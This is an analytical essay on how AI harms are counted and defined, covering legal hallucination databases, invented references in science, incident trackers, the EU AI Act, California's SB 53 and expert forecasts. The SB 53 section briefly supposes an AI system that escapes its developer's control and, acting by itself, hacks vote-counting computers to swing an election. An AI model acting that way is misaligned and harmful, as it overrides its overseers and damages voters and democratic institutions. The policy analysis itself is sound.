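AI systems sometimes invent legal precedents, and some lawyers and litigants submit them without checking. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on such material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reported that the database held 2,334 cases in late November 2026. Earlier that year, when the total was 1,600, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the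 cases came from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada, 74 from Australia and 59 from Britain.

A single case is enough to add a country to the count, so the total of 35 countries is weak evidence of wide reach. The United States has the most recorded cases partly because its court records are easier for Charlotin to get. Relative to population, Canada had more, with about 4.2 recorded cases per million people against 3.3 in the United States.

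For court filings, however, caseload is a more natural denominator than population. The database gained 1,273 cases from the first three quarters of 2026. If about 70 per cent were American, as in the earlier breakdown, that is a rate of roughly 1,200 American cases a year. Bonilla (2025) estimated in *State Courts Play a Key Role in American Life* that state courts handle about 66 million cases a year. Traffic infractions made up about 46 per cent of incoming state cases in 2024 (State Justice Institute, *Court Statistics Project Releases Data*). Federal district courts received 359,059 civil cases in the year to June 2026 (U.S. Courts, *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*, 2026).

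| Possible denominator | Cases a year | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|
| All state-court cases | 66 million | 1 in 55,000 |
| State-court cases except traffic infractions | About 36 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| Federal civil cases | 359,059 | 1 in 300 |

The last rate overstates how often incidents are recorded in federal courts, because it divides state and federal incidents by federal cases alone. All three rates should ideally be based on the number of filings that cite precedents, but these statistics count cases, and one lawsuit can produce dozens of filings while a parking fine may produce none. Still, the table shows that "1,200 a year" could describe anything from a freak event to something a busy federal judge might see every year or two.

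The recorded rate also leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), a study of software for finding false citations, describes checking as largely manual work by lawyers, clerks and judges. If they catch and write about one invented citation in ten, the true number is ten times the recorded number.

The trend is uncertain for the same reason. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November, a pace that would give about 200 for the full quarter. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models, and told Robert that he didn't think there were "that many cases, all things considered". As recently as June, *Who Checks the Citations?* described the problem as growing steadily. The newer figures are a good reason to think it has peaked, though some recent cases may not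 have reached the database yet, and judges may be less likely to remark on a mistake they have seen many times.

The size of a count depends heavily on its rules for inclusion. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases &amp; Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), reached 100 entries in October. It includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that the entries aren't necessarily separate judgments. In his provisional classification, 64 per cent involved people or companies without a lawyer and 18 per cent involved lawyers. These figures don't show that unrepresented litigants are more careless, because if they also submitted 64 per cent of all filings in these courts, their rate would be no higher than average.

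Neither count measures magnitude. A tally would count each of the following incidents once, though their consequences differed. In May 2026 a Louisiana judge found seven false or misrepresented quotations in a lawyer's motion, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course, but still granted part of the motion. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who kept submitting invented cases after warnings, and whose client lost by default.

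Errors by judges are probably worse for the courts than errors by the parties. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a Mississippi federal judge whose restraining order cited a non-existent appeal decision and statements from fictitious people, after a law clerk used AI. Only a handful of such orders may exist, but a litigant can do much less about a judge's invented precedent than about an opponent's. An appeal court did catch the errors and later removed the judge from the case, which is evidence that the system can still correct itself.

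### Invented references and AI-written reviews in science

Science has a better denominator, because conferences publish all the papers they accept. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit of 17,842 papers from three computational linguistics conferences. The auditors found invented references in 295 of them, or 1.7 per cent. The share rose from 0.28 per cent in 2024 to 2.59 per cent in 2025.

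The rate also depends on whether papers or references are counted. If each paper had 40 references and each affected paper had one invented one, only 0.04 per cent of references would be false. The 1.7 per cent figure is more useful to an editor deciding how many papers to check, and the 0.04 per cent figure to a reader deciding whether to trust a given reference. Neither figure shows whether the papers' findings were wrong. An invented reference in a paragraph on earlier work may do no damage beyond wasting the reader's time, while one that supports a key assumption could mislead a whole line of research. The audit also covers only one field, whose authors may use AI more than historians do.

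Auditors can mistake a misspelled title or an obscure source for an invented reference, and both existed long before chatbots. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) avoids this problem by tracking the overall share of references that match no known source, instead of labelling individual references. It treats any rise above the level before language models as the effect of AI. If 2 per cent failed to match before and 2.5 per cent do now, the estimated effect is half a percentage point. But this method would also attribute to AI the effect of any other recent change, such as a fashion for citing blog posts that databases don't cover.

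Laboratory error rates can't replace such counts. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a test in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, invented answers to 58 per cent of questions about federal court cases. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* treats such results as an upper bound, because people catch some of the errors before they publish.

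AI-written peer reviews, the reports in which scientists judge each other's papers, are harder to count than invented references. There is no catalogue to check a review against, so researchers need a detector that guesses from the style, and the detector's own errors can swamp the result. Suppose a conference receives 10,000 reviews, of which AI wrote 500. A detector that catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 2 per cent of human reviews will flag 450 + 190 = 640, or 6.4 per cent. Anyone who knows both error rates can correct for them:

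True share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

This gives (0.064 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), which is the correct 5 per cent. But if the false alarm rate were 4 per cent, the same 640 flags would imply a true share of only 2.8 per cent. A published share is therefore hard to interpret without the error rate, preferably measured on reviews from the same field. The conference also couldn't safely punish the people it flagged, since 190 of the 640 wrote their own reviews.

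Even a perfect detector of AI text would not show how much harm AI does to peer review. It could flag a reviewer who reads a paper closely and asks a chatbot to tidy the English, which is still doing the job, along with one who pastes in the paper and submits whatever comes back. Editors could learn more by planting a known error in some papers and checking how often each kind of review finds it.

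### What incident databases can count

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI, mostly for uses where no court or conference keeps records. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a Massachusetts Institute of Technology database of 1,498 incidents. Malicious actors account for 567 of them (38 per cent), and socioeconomic and environmental harms for 24 (1.6 per cent).

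These are shares of reported incidents, which may be very different from shares of harm. A newspaper can report a deepfake fraud, which has a victim and a date, but if a generation of clerks gradually stops learning to read cases closely, there is no single event to report. The harms that Hartzog and Silbey describe would mostly be missing from such a database even if they were well under way, so an empty category is weak evidence that no harm is occurring.

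Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. If AI causes 1,000 harms one year and people report 5 per cent of them, the database gains 50 entries. If harms fall to 800 the next year but reporting rises to 10 per cent, it gains 80. The databases are useful for showing that a kind of harm has happened at least once, and for finding cases to study. Researchers can't calculate a rate of harm from them, because they don't record how often people used the same systems without harm.

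Comparing databases that overlap can help estimate how many incidents they miss. If one tracker lists 60 incidents, another lists 100, and 50 appear in both, the second includes five in six of the first's incidents. If it includes the same share of all incidents, there are about 120 in total. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch. The estimate will be too low if both trackers draw on the same newspapers, and neither tracker can include incidents that no one made public.

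### Do the concentration studies show that democracy is most at risk?

Two studies apply measures of inequality to incident data, and both put political or democratic harms fairly high. Economists use these measures for income. The Lorenz curve plots the share of all income that the poorest 10 per cent of people receive, then the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. The Gini coefficient summarises the curve in one number, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and close to 1 if one person has it all.

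Applied to harm across courts, the Gini coefficient would directly measure how concentrated the harm is. It is 0 if 400 courts each make five extra errors, and 0.9975 if one court makes all 2,000. The two studies measure something other than the concentration of harm.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) used 816 expert annotations of incidents, each of which names a kind of harm and a group it affected. They ranked nine groups by how serious it is to harm them. The general public ranked highest, followed by the public sector and vulnerable groups, and artists ranked lowest. A kind of harm scores highly if the groups it affects are near the top of this ranking. Political and economic harm scored highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm scored lowest, at 0.51.

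The result depends heavily on the order of the groups. Political harm mostly affects governments and the public, and it ranks first because Vei and colleagues put those groups at the top. If they had reversed the order, its score would have been 0.15, the lowest of the nine kinds, and financial harm would have come first. They call their order illustrative and report that political harm could score anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86 under other orders. Swapping a few neighbouring groups barely changed the ranking, which suggests that small disagreements about the order matter little. The score also doesn't measure whether a harm is concentrated on a few victims. A harm that fell entirely on the general public, the largest group on the list, would get the top score even if it were spread as widely as possible.

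The study of the MIT data measures how incidents are distributed over five levels of severity. A kind of harm scores highly if most incidents have the same severity rating, whatever that rating is. Environmental harm ranks first with 0.461, just below the 0.462 it would score if every incident had the same rating. Nearly all the incidents share the lowest rating, because hardly any of the 1,498 did much direct damage to the environment. Harm to democracy ranks fifth of ten, largely for the same reason. One of the study's two main indices ranks the kinds of harm in exactly the reverse order of the study's ranking by direct severity.

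Giudici and colleagues state that a high score doesn't by itself mean that the harm is more severe, happens more often, affects more people or matters more to society. They still suggest that the high-scoring categories may deserve closer attention when governments set priorities. It is hard to see why, given what drives the scores. Neither study is evidence that AI harms democracy more, or less, than it harms other things. To find that out from incidents, researchers would need to know how many people each one affected and how many similar uses of AI went well.

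### Another meaning of "reach"

Some authors use "reach" for a different property, and the EU's AI Act uses the word in its own way. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats reach as one of seven dimensions of a risk and gives it two values. Reach is internalised if the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity, and externalised if they spill over to others.

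Knowing who bears a harm helps to predict who will try to prevent it. A lawyer who loses a case through an invented citation has a reason to check the next brief. But some of the harm falls on others. The Straits Times reported a New York judge's warning that such blunders waste the opposing party's money and the court's time. A lawyer who ignores that harm will check too little, so courts may need fines to get lawyers to check enough.

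Whether a harm is internalised or externalised doesn't determine how many people suffer. A faulty budgeting app could cost each of its ten million users $20, which would be an internalised harm. A chatbot's false accusation could ruin one bystander, which would be an externalised harm. Chin classes attacks with biological and nuclear weapons as internalised, although they could have millions of victims, most of whom would have had nothing to do with the AI. Chin doesn't try to estimate probability or severity and admits that the choice of dimensions is subjective. An author who borrows the term should say which meaning they intend.

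## What do laws and company safety policies count as severe?

Legislatures have more reason than authors to define severe harm exactly, because companies need to know whether a law applies to them. American lawmakers have mostly defined it by the number of deaths or the dollar value of the damage, which leaves out damage to courts and elections. European lawmakers include democracy and fundamental rights among the things they protect, but rarely specify how much damage to them counts as severe.

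### "Society as a whole" in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The definition on the European Commission's site has three parts. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through either the models' reach or actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the models. The amending law of July 2026 did not change this definition (Council of the European Union, 2026).

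A failing court system would surely harm society as a whole. Lawmakers also named democratic processes in their statement of reasons, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* reproduces. But the Act sets no figure for when an impact becomes "significant". Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category rather than resolving the uncertainty. Flexibility is useful because the technology changes quickly, but it also lets a company and a regulator draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence.

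The numbers that do appear measure computing power and customers. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Under an annex on the Future of Life Institute's site, they also presume that a model has a high impact because of its reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This second threshold measures exposure rather than harm. If a country had 400 trial courts and all of them relied on one model, they would make up at most 4 per cent of the 10,000 users, although one fault could disable the whole judiciary. The Commission could still designate the model, because its *Recital 111* describes an overall assessment in which the number of users is only one criterion.

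The computing threshold is also becoming outdated. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code for these models said they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would face the systemic-risk duties. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to update it.

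An old, cheap drafting tool could damage every court in Europe without posing a systemic risk as the Act defines it, because the harm wouldn't be specific to the most advanced models. The tool would probably fall under a different part of the Act, which lists tools that help judges interpret the law as "high-risk". The duties for systems on that list begin on 2 December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

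Two definitions in the Act are more concrete about harm to rights or to the public. One is "serious incident", an event that companies may have to report. A single death is enough. Harm to property or the environment has to be "serious", but any breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights counts, however small. An unfair trial caused by an AI system could therefore qualify, but the definition doesn't separate incidents by scale, so 10,000 unfair trials would fall in the same category as one.

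The other is "widespread infringement", which measures reach by the number of countries affected. Roughly, a breach is widespread if the same operator commits it in at least three member states at once, or if it harms people's collective interests in at least two states besides the one it came from. A tool that corrupted all the courts of one country might not qualify, even though a much milder breach in three countries would.

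### What companies promise to estimate under EU rules

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting the systemic-risk duties. Companies that sign it promise to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk they identify. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls risk modelling and estimation a major advance over current practice.

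How much of an advance this is depends on the format, which companies can choose. They may give a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a pair of phrases such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high", or numerical ranges. A company can therefore comply by using words like those that readers interpreted so differently from one another in the experiments on probability words. The Code's one numerical example expresses severity in euros, which is a poor unit for damage to a court.

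Companies must also decide in advance how much risk they will accept. The Code singles out four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, a company must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, and the Code notes that it could undermine democratic processes. The manipulation tiers are the clearest case of a compulsory threshold for something close to institutional harm.

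But the threshold applies to the model, not the institution. A company might test how many volunteers change their voting intention after talking to its chatbot, and set the tier at 5 or 30 per cent. The Code doesn't specify which, and neither figure would show how many elections the model could swing. Other institutional harms, such as threats to democratic processes and the concentration of power, appear only in a list of examples that companies should draw on when they look for risks. If a company decides that one of these is a systemic risk, it may use other criteria where tiers aren't suitable.

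Signatories also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and may give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This indicates when a dangerous capability might arrive, but the capability may exist for years before anybody does serious harm with it, or may never lead to harm.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, addresses institutions more directly. It requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections. As Gasiola and colleagues point out, it refers to likelihood and severity much as the AI Act does. Its recitals also suggest considering how many people a harm affects and whether it is reversible, so the law covers all three quantities in principle. But the platforms choose the scales, so if a faked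 video is likely to reach two million voters, a platform could rate the harm "high" because of the audience or "low" because few of them would change their vote.

### Deaths and dollars in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually known as SB 53, has the precise thresholds that the European laws lack. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's advanced model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes in a single incident:

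- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property

The incident must also involve the model doing one of four things. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* lists these as helping to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, conducting a cyberattack, doing something that would be a crime if a person did it, and escaping the control of its developer or user. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that cyberattacks and crimes count only if they lack "meaningful human oversight", and that the law excludes harm from lawful activity by the federal government.

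Suppose an AI system, acting by itself, hacks the computers that count votes and hands a national election to the loser. SB 53's definition of a catastrophe covers this kind of behaviour, but only if more than 50 people are killed or badly hurt, or more than $1 billion of property is lost. The slow damage that Hartzog and Silbey fear is even further from the definition, which requires the harm to come from a single incident.

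SB 53 requires both a dangerous behaviour and damage that meets the death or dollar threshold, as an official analysis for the California State Assembly makes clear. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the behaviours alongside the thresholds as if any one of them were enough, a misreading that would make the stolen election count as a catastrophe.

SB 53's casualty and damage thresholds are fairly consistent with each other. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $13 million per life, 51 deaths are worth about $660 million. An earlier version of the bill, also analysed for the California State Assembly, set the casualty threshold at more than 100 people, and 101 deaths would be worth about $1.3 billion. Both figures are much closer to $1 billion than the matching thresholds in the Delphi study's severity scale were to each other. But SB 53 also counts serious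 injuries, so an incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would qualify.

The law's only standard for likelihood is that a risk be "foreseeable and material". A developer that sees a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year can't tell from those words whether the risk is material. When New York's RAISE Act was still a bill, it required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. If a court took "probable" to mean more likely than not, a 40 per cent chance of mass death would fall outside the definition. The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it to follow California's law more closely.

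### What the companies' own policies leave out

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that describe which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. They revise the frameworks often, so any comparison needs to include the date of each version.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used almost the same figures for catastrophic risk. These thresholds are far higher than those in California's SB 53. A disaster that killed 500 people would be catastrophic under that law but would not meet either company's definition.

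The companies have disagreed about manipulation. OpenAI's 2025 policy dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracked and left it to usage rules and guidelines on how its models should behave. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm. Anthropic's 2025 policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for manipulation. None of the three companies had a threshold for concentration of power.

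OpenAI explained that it would track a capability only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Damage to institutions often doesn't meet the "measurable" criterion, and much of it is slow. Slow damage could still meet the last criterion if nobody could repair it, which may be true of the lost skills and norms that Hartzog and Silbey describe. But a company that hasn't tried to measure such damage can easily conclude that it isn't measurable.

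The nonprofit METR has published a template for companies writing a framework in line with the EU's Code. In its cyberattack example, risk reaches the unacceptable level when a model can carry out attacks of a given sophistication by itself. Like the Code's tiers, this threshold is based on capability, which a company can test before release, whereas it can count victims only afterwards.

### Do physical harms get numbers while institutions get adjectives?

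| Text | Physical or financial harm | Harm to institutions | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, systemic risk | No figure | "Society as a whole"; no figure | "Reasonably foreseeable" |
| AI Act, serious incident | One death; "serious" property damage | Any breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | Has already happened |
| Code of Practice | Company chooses the scale | Compulsory capability tiers for manipulation only | Words or numbers |
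| Digital Services Act | No figure | Elections and civic discourse; no figure | Platform estimates it |
| SB 53 | More than 50 people or $1 billion | None | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars | None | "Plausible" |

California's law and OpenAI's policy use numbers to define severe physical harm, but not harm to institutions. EU law mostly describes both kinds of harm in words. It gives institutions more prominence, but doesn't measure harm to them any better. All of these texts are least precise about likelihood, since none sets a numerical probability above which a risk becomes unacceptable.

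Gasiola and colleagues report that the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act concluded that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least in money. But courts sometimes put a monetary value on such effects. In *Bindl v Commission*, an EU court awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully sent his personal data abroad. If ten million people had the same claim, they would be owed €4 billion, but that figure would not measure whether they still trusted the Commission with their data.

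An advantage of measuring harm in deaths and dollars is that courts already know how to establish both. But a legislature could also measure harm to institutions directly, without converting it into money. For example, it could define a catastrophe to include an incident that forces a country to rerun a national election, or one that stops a quarter of its courts from hearing cases for a month.

### Three ways to combine probability and severity

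The AI Act defines risk as the "combination" of probability and severity, but lawmakers didn't explain how to combine them. Gasiola and colleagues found that the Commission hadn't set out a method either, and they describe three possible readings. In the first, expected harm, the regulator multiplies probability by severity. In the second, balancing, the regulator weighs the expected harm against the benefits of the system's purpose, and then weighs what regulation would achieve against its drawbacks. In the third, severity first, the regulator sorts systems by how bad the harm would be and considers probability only for those above some threshold of severity.

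The three can classify the same system differently. In an invented example, a city wants station cameras that recognise faces in real time, to help find missing children. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance that officials will use the cameras to track protesters, a harm the regulator rates at 90 points out of 100. Finding the children is worth 2 points a year. Requiring a court order for each search would cut the chance of misuse to 0.5 per cent, but its drawbacks would amount to 0.3 points.

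| Reading | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 2% × 90 = 1.8, below the regulator's line of 5 | No special duties |
| Balancing | Net benefit: 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 without the rule; 2 − 0.45 − 0.3 = 1.25 with it; 0 with a ban | Allowed, with court orders |
| Severity first | 90 is above the regulator's line of 80 | Banned, unless misuse proves extremely unlikely |

Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a mixture of severity first and balancing. Their main evidence is its ban on police use of real-time face recognition and similar systems in public places, which has exceptions but doesn't depend on the probability of harm. They see balancing in the rule on systems that detect emotions at work, which the Act generally bans but allows for medical or safety purposes. The inference is reasonable, but lawmakers might also have banned police face recognition because they thought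 misuse was likely, in which case the ban would also fit the expected-harm reading.

One reason to assess the severity of harms to institutions before their probability is that the probability is so hard to estimate. A regulator who started with probability might dismiss a coup as unlikely without considering how bad it would be. But almost any general-purpose tool could contribute to something terrible, so a regulator who ignored probability altogether would end up investigating almost everything.

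### Choosing the method that gives the best answer

The three readings make it easier for companies to engage in "risk hacking", the self-serving choice of method that Gasiola and colleagues warn about. Under the AI Act, the supplier of a system on the high-risk list can avoid the high-risk label by concluding that its system poses no significant risk. The supplier of a court drafting tool could use expected harm, since serious failures are rare, while the supplier of a tool that often makes trivial mistakes could argue that severity should come first.

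Companies can also choose how cautious to be about uncertain data. Suppose a supplier tests 1,000 AI-drafted judgments and finds harmful errors in three. The best estimate of the error rate is 0.3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.06 to 0.87 per cent. If judges use the tool in 200,000 cases a year, that range corresponds to between about 120 and 1,750 harmful errors. The supplier could report only the lower figure without falsifying anything, since both come from the same test.

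Gasiola and colleagues note that regulators may also favour higher estimates of risk, because classifying a system as high-risk lets them scrutinise it more closely. Requiring severity first wouldn't end the problem, because a company could then argue over whether a harm was "severe" instead of whether it was likely. A regulator could do more by setting the method before anyone knows which products it will favour.

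### How a risk matrix can get the order wrong

Many organisations combine probability and severity in a risk matrix, a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. The EU's Code lists matrices among the acceptable formats. A justice ministry might use this one, with severity measured in wrong judgments:

| | Minor (under 100) | Moderate (100 to 1,000) | Major (over 1,000) |
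|---|---|---|---|
| Likely (over 50%) | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (10 to 50%) | Low | Medium | High |
| Unlikely (under 10%) | Low | Low | Medium |

Now compare three risks:

- Risk A: 45% chance × 900 wrong judgments = 405 expected, rated medium
- Risk B: 55% chance × 110 wrong judgments = about 60 expected, rated high
- Risk C: 5% chance × 100,000 wrong judgments = 5,000 expected, rated medium

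The ministry would deal with B first, although A's expected harm is almost seven times B's and C's is more than 80 times B's. B is just above the line for "likely", and C is in a column with no upper limit.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such reversals are a general problem. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of risks. When severe harms are rare and mild ones are common, matrices can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Risks to institutions often follow this pattern, since small errors happen every week and court systems rarely collapse.

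Matrices have a reasonable defence. Cox's test compares the matrix with a ranking by the product of probability and severity, and Kaplan and Garrick had good reasons for not reducing risk to that product. A ministry that cares most about severity can colour the whole "major" column red. A matrix also makes a committee discuss both likelihood and severity, without requiring more precision than the members have. If they can only place a risk's probability somewhere between 10 and 50 per cent, multiplying exact figures would hide that uncertainty.

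Better bands also limit how badly the ratings can misorder risks. Suppose each band on both axes covers a tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 per cent or 100 to 1,000 wrong judgments, and the rating goes up by one with each step along either axis. A risk rated one level lower than another can still have almost ten times the expected harm, but a risk rated two levels lower can never have more. The ministry could then trust differences of two or more levels and look more closely at smaller ones.

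Even a well-designed matrix has only two axes, so it has to combine reach and severity on one of them. A ministry can avoid this by rating the damage to each court separately from the number of courts affected.

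## Where do the probabilities come from, and how reliable are they?

Even with a well-designed risk matrix, a ministry has to estimate how likely each harm is. Officials can count past cases of a common harm, but for a rare or new one they have to ask people what they expect or use the rate of events that seem similar. Researchers have used both methods to estimate risks from AI and risks to democracy, and their answers range from well under 1 per cent to 70 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences between the questions.

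### Asking 272 experts

The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues came from 37 countries. They first answered questions about 24 AI risks in September 2025 and could revise their answers in October and again in November. About four in five completed all three rounds.

Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of the severity scale to show how likely they thought each level of harm was by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations carry on as they are and add no new safeguards aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", governments and organisations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

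Two of the 24 risks are close to the threat models for institutions. One is power centralisation, in which AI concentrates power and resources among those who control it. On average, experts gave it an 18.0 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm under business as usual (95 per cent confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8). The other is false or misleading information, which they gave a 12.8 per cent chance (8.9 to 18.1). With pragmatic mitigations, the estimates fell to 11 per cent for power centralisation and between 5 and 10 per cent for false or misleading information. One expert expected power centralisation to persist because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits.

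Neither figure is the probability that an institution will fail. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, gives the collapse of democratic norms as one example of a catastrophe, but a large enough financial loss also counts, even if elections continue as before. The second category covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, and deliberate disinformation campaigns are a separate category.

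The confidence interval shows roughly how far the average might have moved if the researchers had recruited a different group of similar experts. If the experts all made the same mistake, the interval could be narrow and still exclude the true value. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

An average can also differ a lot from what a typical expert thinks. If nine experts say 1 per cent and the tenth says 90 per cent, the mean is 9.9 per cent, although nobody gave an answer near that. The Delphi experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without historical precedents, such as power centralisation.

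The panel may also have been more worried than experts in general. Some members nominated themselves, and only a fifth of the 826 people known to have been invited completed the survey. People who study a risk may do so because it alarms them, though they may also know things about it that others don't.

The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be calculated from the separate estimates alone, because it also depends on how the risks are related. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If each of those 18 had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would range from 10 per cent, if they all described the same catastrophe, to 85 per cent, if they were independent. The researchers didn't ask for this combined probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. Some of the categories also overlap by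 definition. For example, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

### How the definition changes the number

Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 much lower, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. But they set the threshold at about 800 million deaths, a tenth of humanity, while the Delphi study set it at one million and also counted other kinds of harm. Because the thresholds differ, the estimates are compatible, even though the study's figure for power centralisation is about 50 times the highest tournament estimate.

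The two exercises also involved different people, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the definition. A survey that put two thresholds to the same people is more informative. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned its regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these answers for the median expert:

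| Event by 2050 | Probability |
|---|---|
| An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% |
| An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity within five years, if AI progress is rapid | 5% |
| The same catastrophe, if AI progress is slow | 1% |

The median superforecaster gave the first event a probability of 70 per cent, and the median member of the public gave it 35 per cent. The experts' probabilities fell by a factor of 12 to 62 when the threshold rose from 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity. Changing the definition can therefore produce a gap about as wide as the one between the Delphi study and the tournaments.

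Even allowing for that, the Delphi experts look more pessimistic than the panel's, perhaps partly because the Delphi study reported means and the panel reported medians. The panel's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it occurs, will come by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62 per cent chance that it occurs gives about a 16 per cent chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, with a far higher threshold for deaths. The comparison is rough, because medians don't strictly multiply and the Delphi study counted harms that the panel's question left out.

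Whether a forecast comes true can depend on small details of wording. The panel's median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered a suspension of foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order didn't count because the company had already released both models.

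### What the panel expects for democracies

In one question directly about institutions, the panel forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index will class as authoritarian in 2040. Two are classed that way now, China and Russia. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expects roughly the same number in 2040. If AI progress is so rapid that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert sees about a 25 per cent chance of four or more, and a 5 per cent chance of five or more.

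This comes closer to a complete risk claim than anything in the three threat models. It names the countries at risk, uses an outside index to decide what counts as authoritarian, and gives a date and a probability. But it doesn't show how much AI adds to the risk. The forecast that makes no assumption about AI gives a number of countries rather than a probability, and someone who expects that number to stay at two could still see a 20 per cent chance of it reaching four. To isolate AI's effect, the panel would also have to estimate the probability of the same outcome if AI progress is slow.

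The experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought it would widen the range of possible political outcomes, mostly in the undemocratic direction.

Forecasts about American democracy vary just as much with the wording. *Prediction markets* and forecasting sites gave these odds in October 2025, as collected in *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible*:

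| Question | Site | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The US won't be a democracy by 2030 | Metaculus | 25% |
| V-Dem won't class the US as a liberal democracy at the end of Donald Trump's term | Manifold | 39% |
| Trump is in power beyond 2028 | Metaculus | 3% |

An author could cite any of these as the chance that American democracy fails. The collection warns that many of its questions have poor criteria for deciding the answer.

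### Have forecasters been right?

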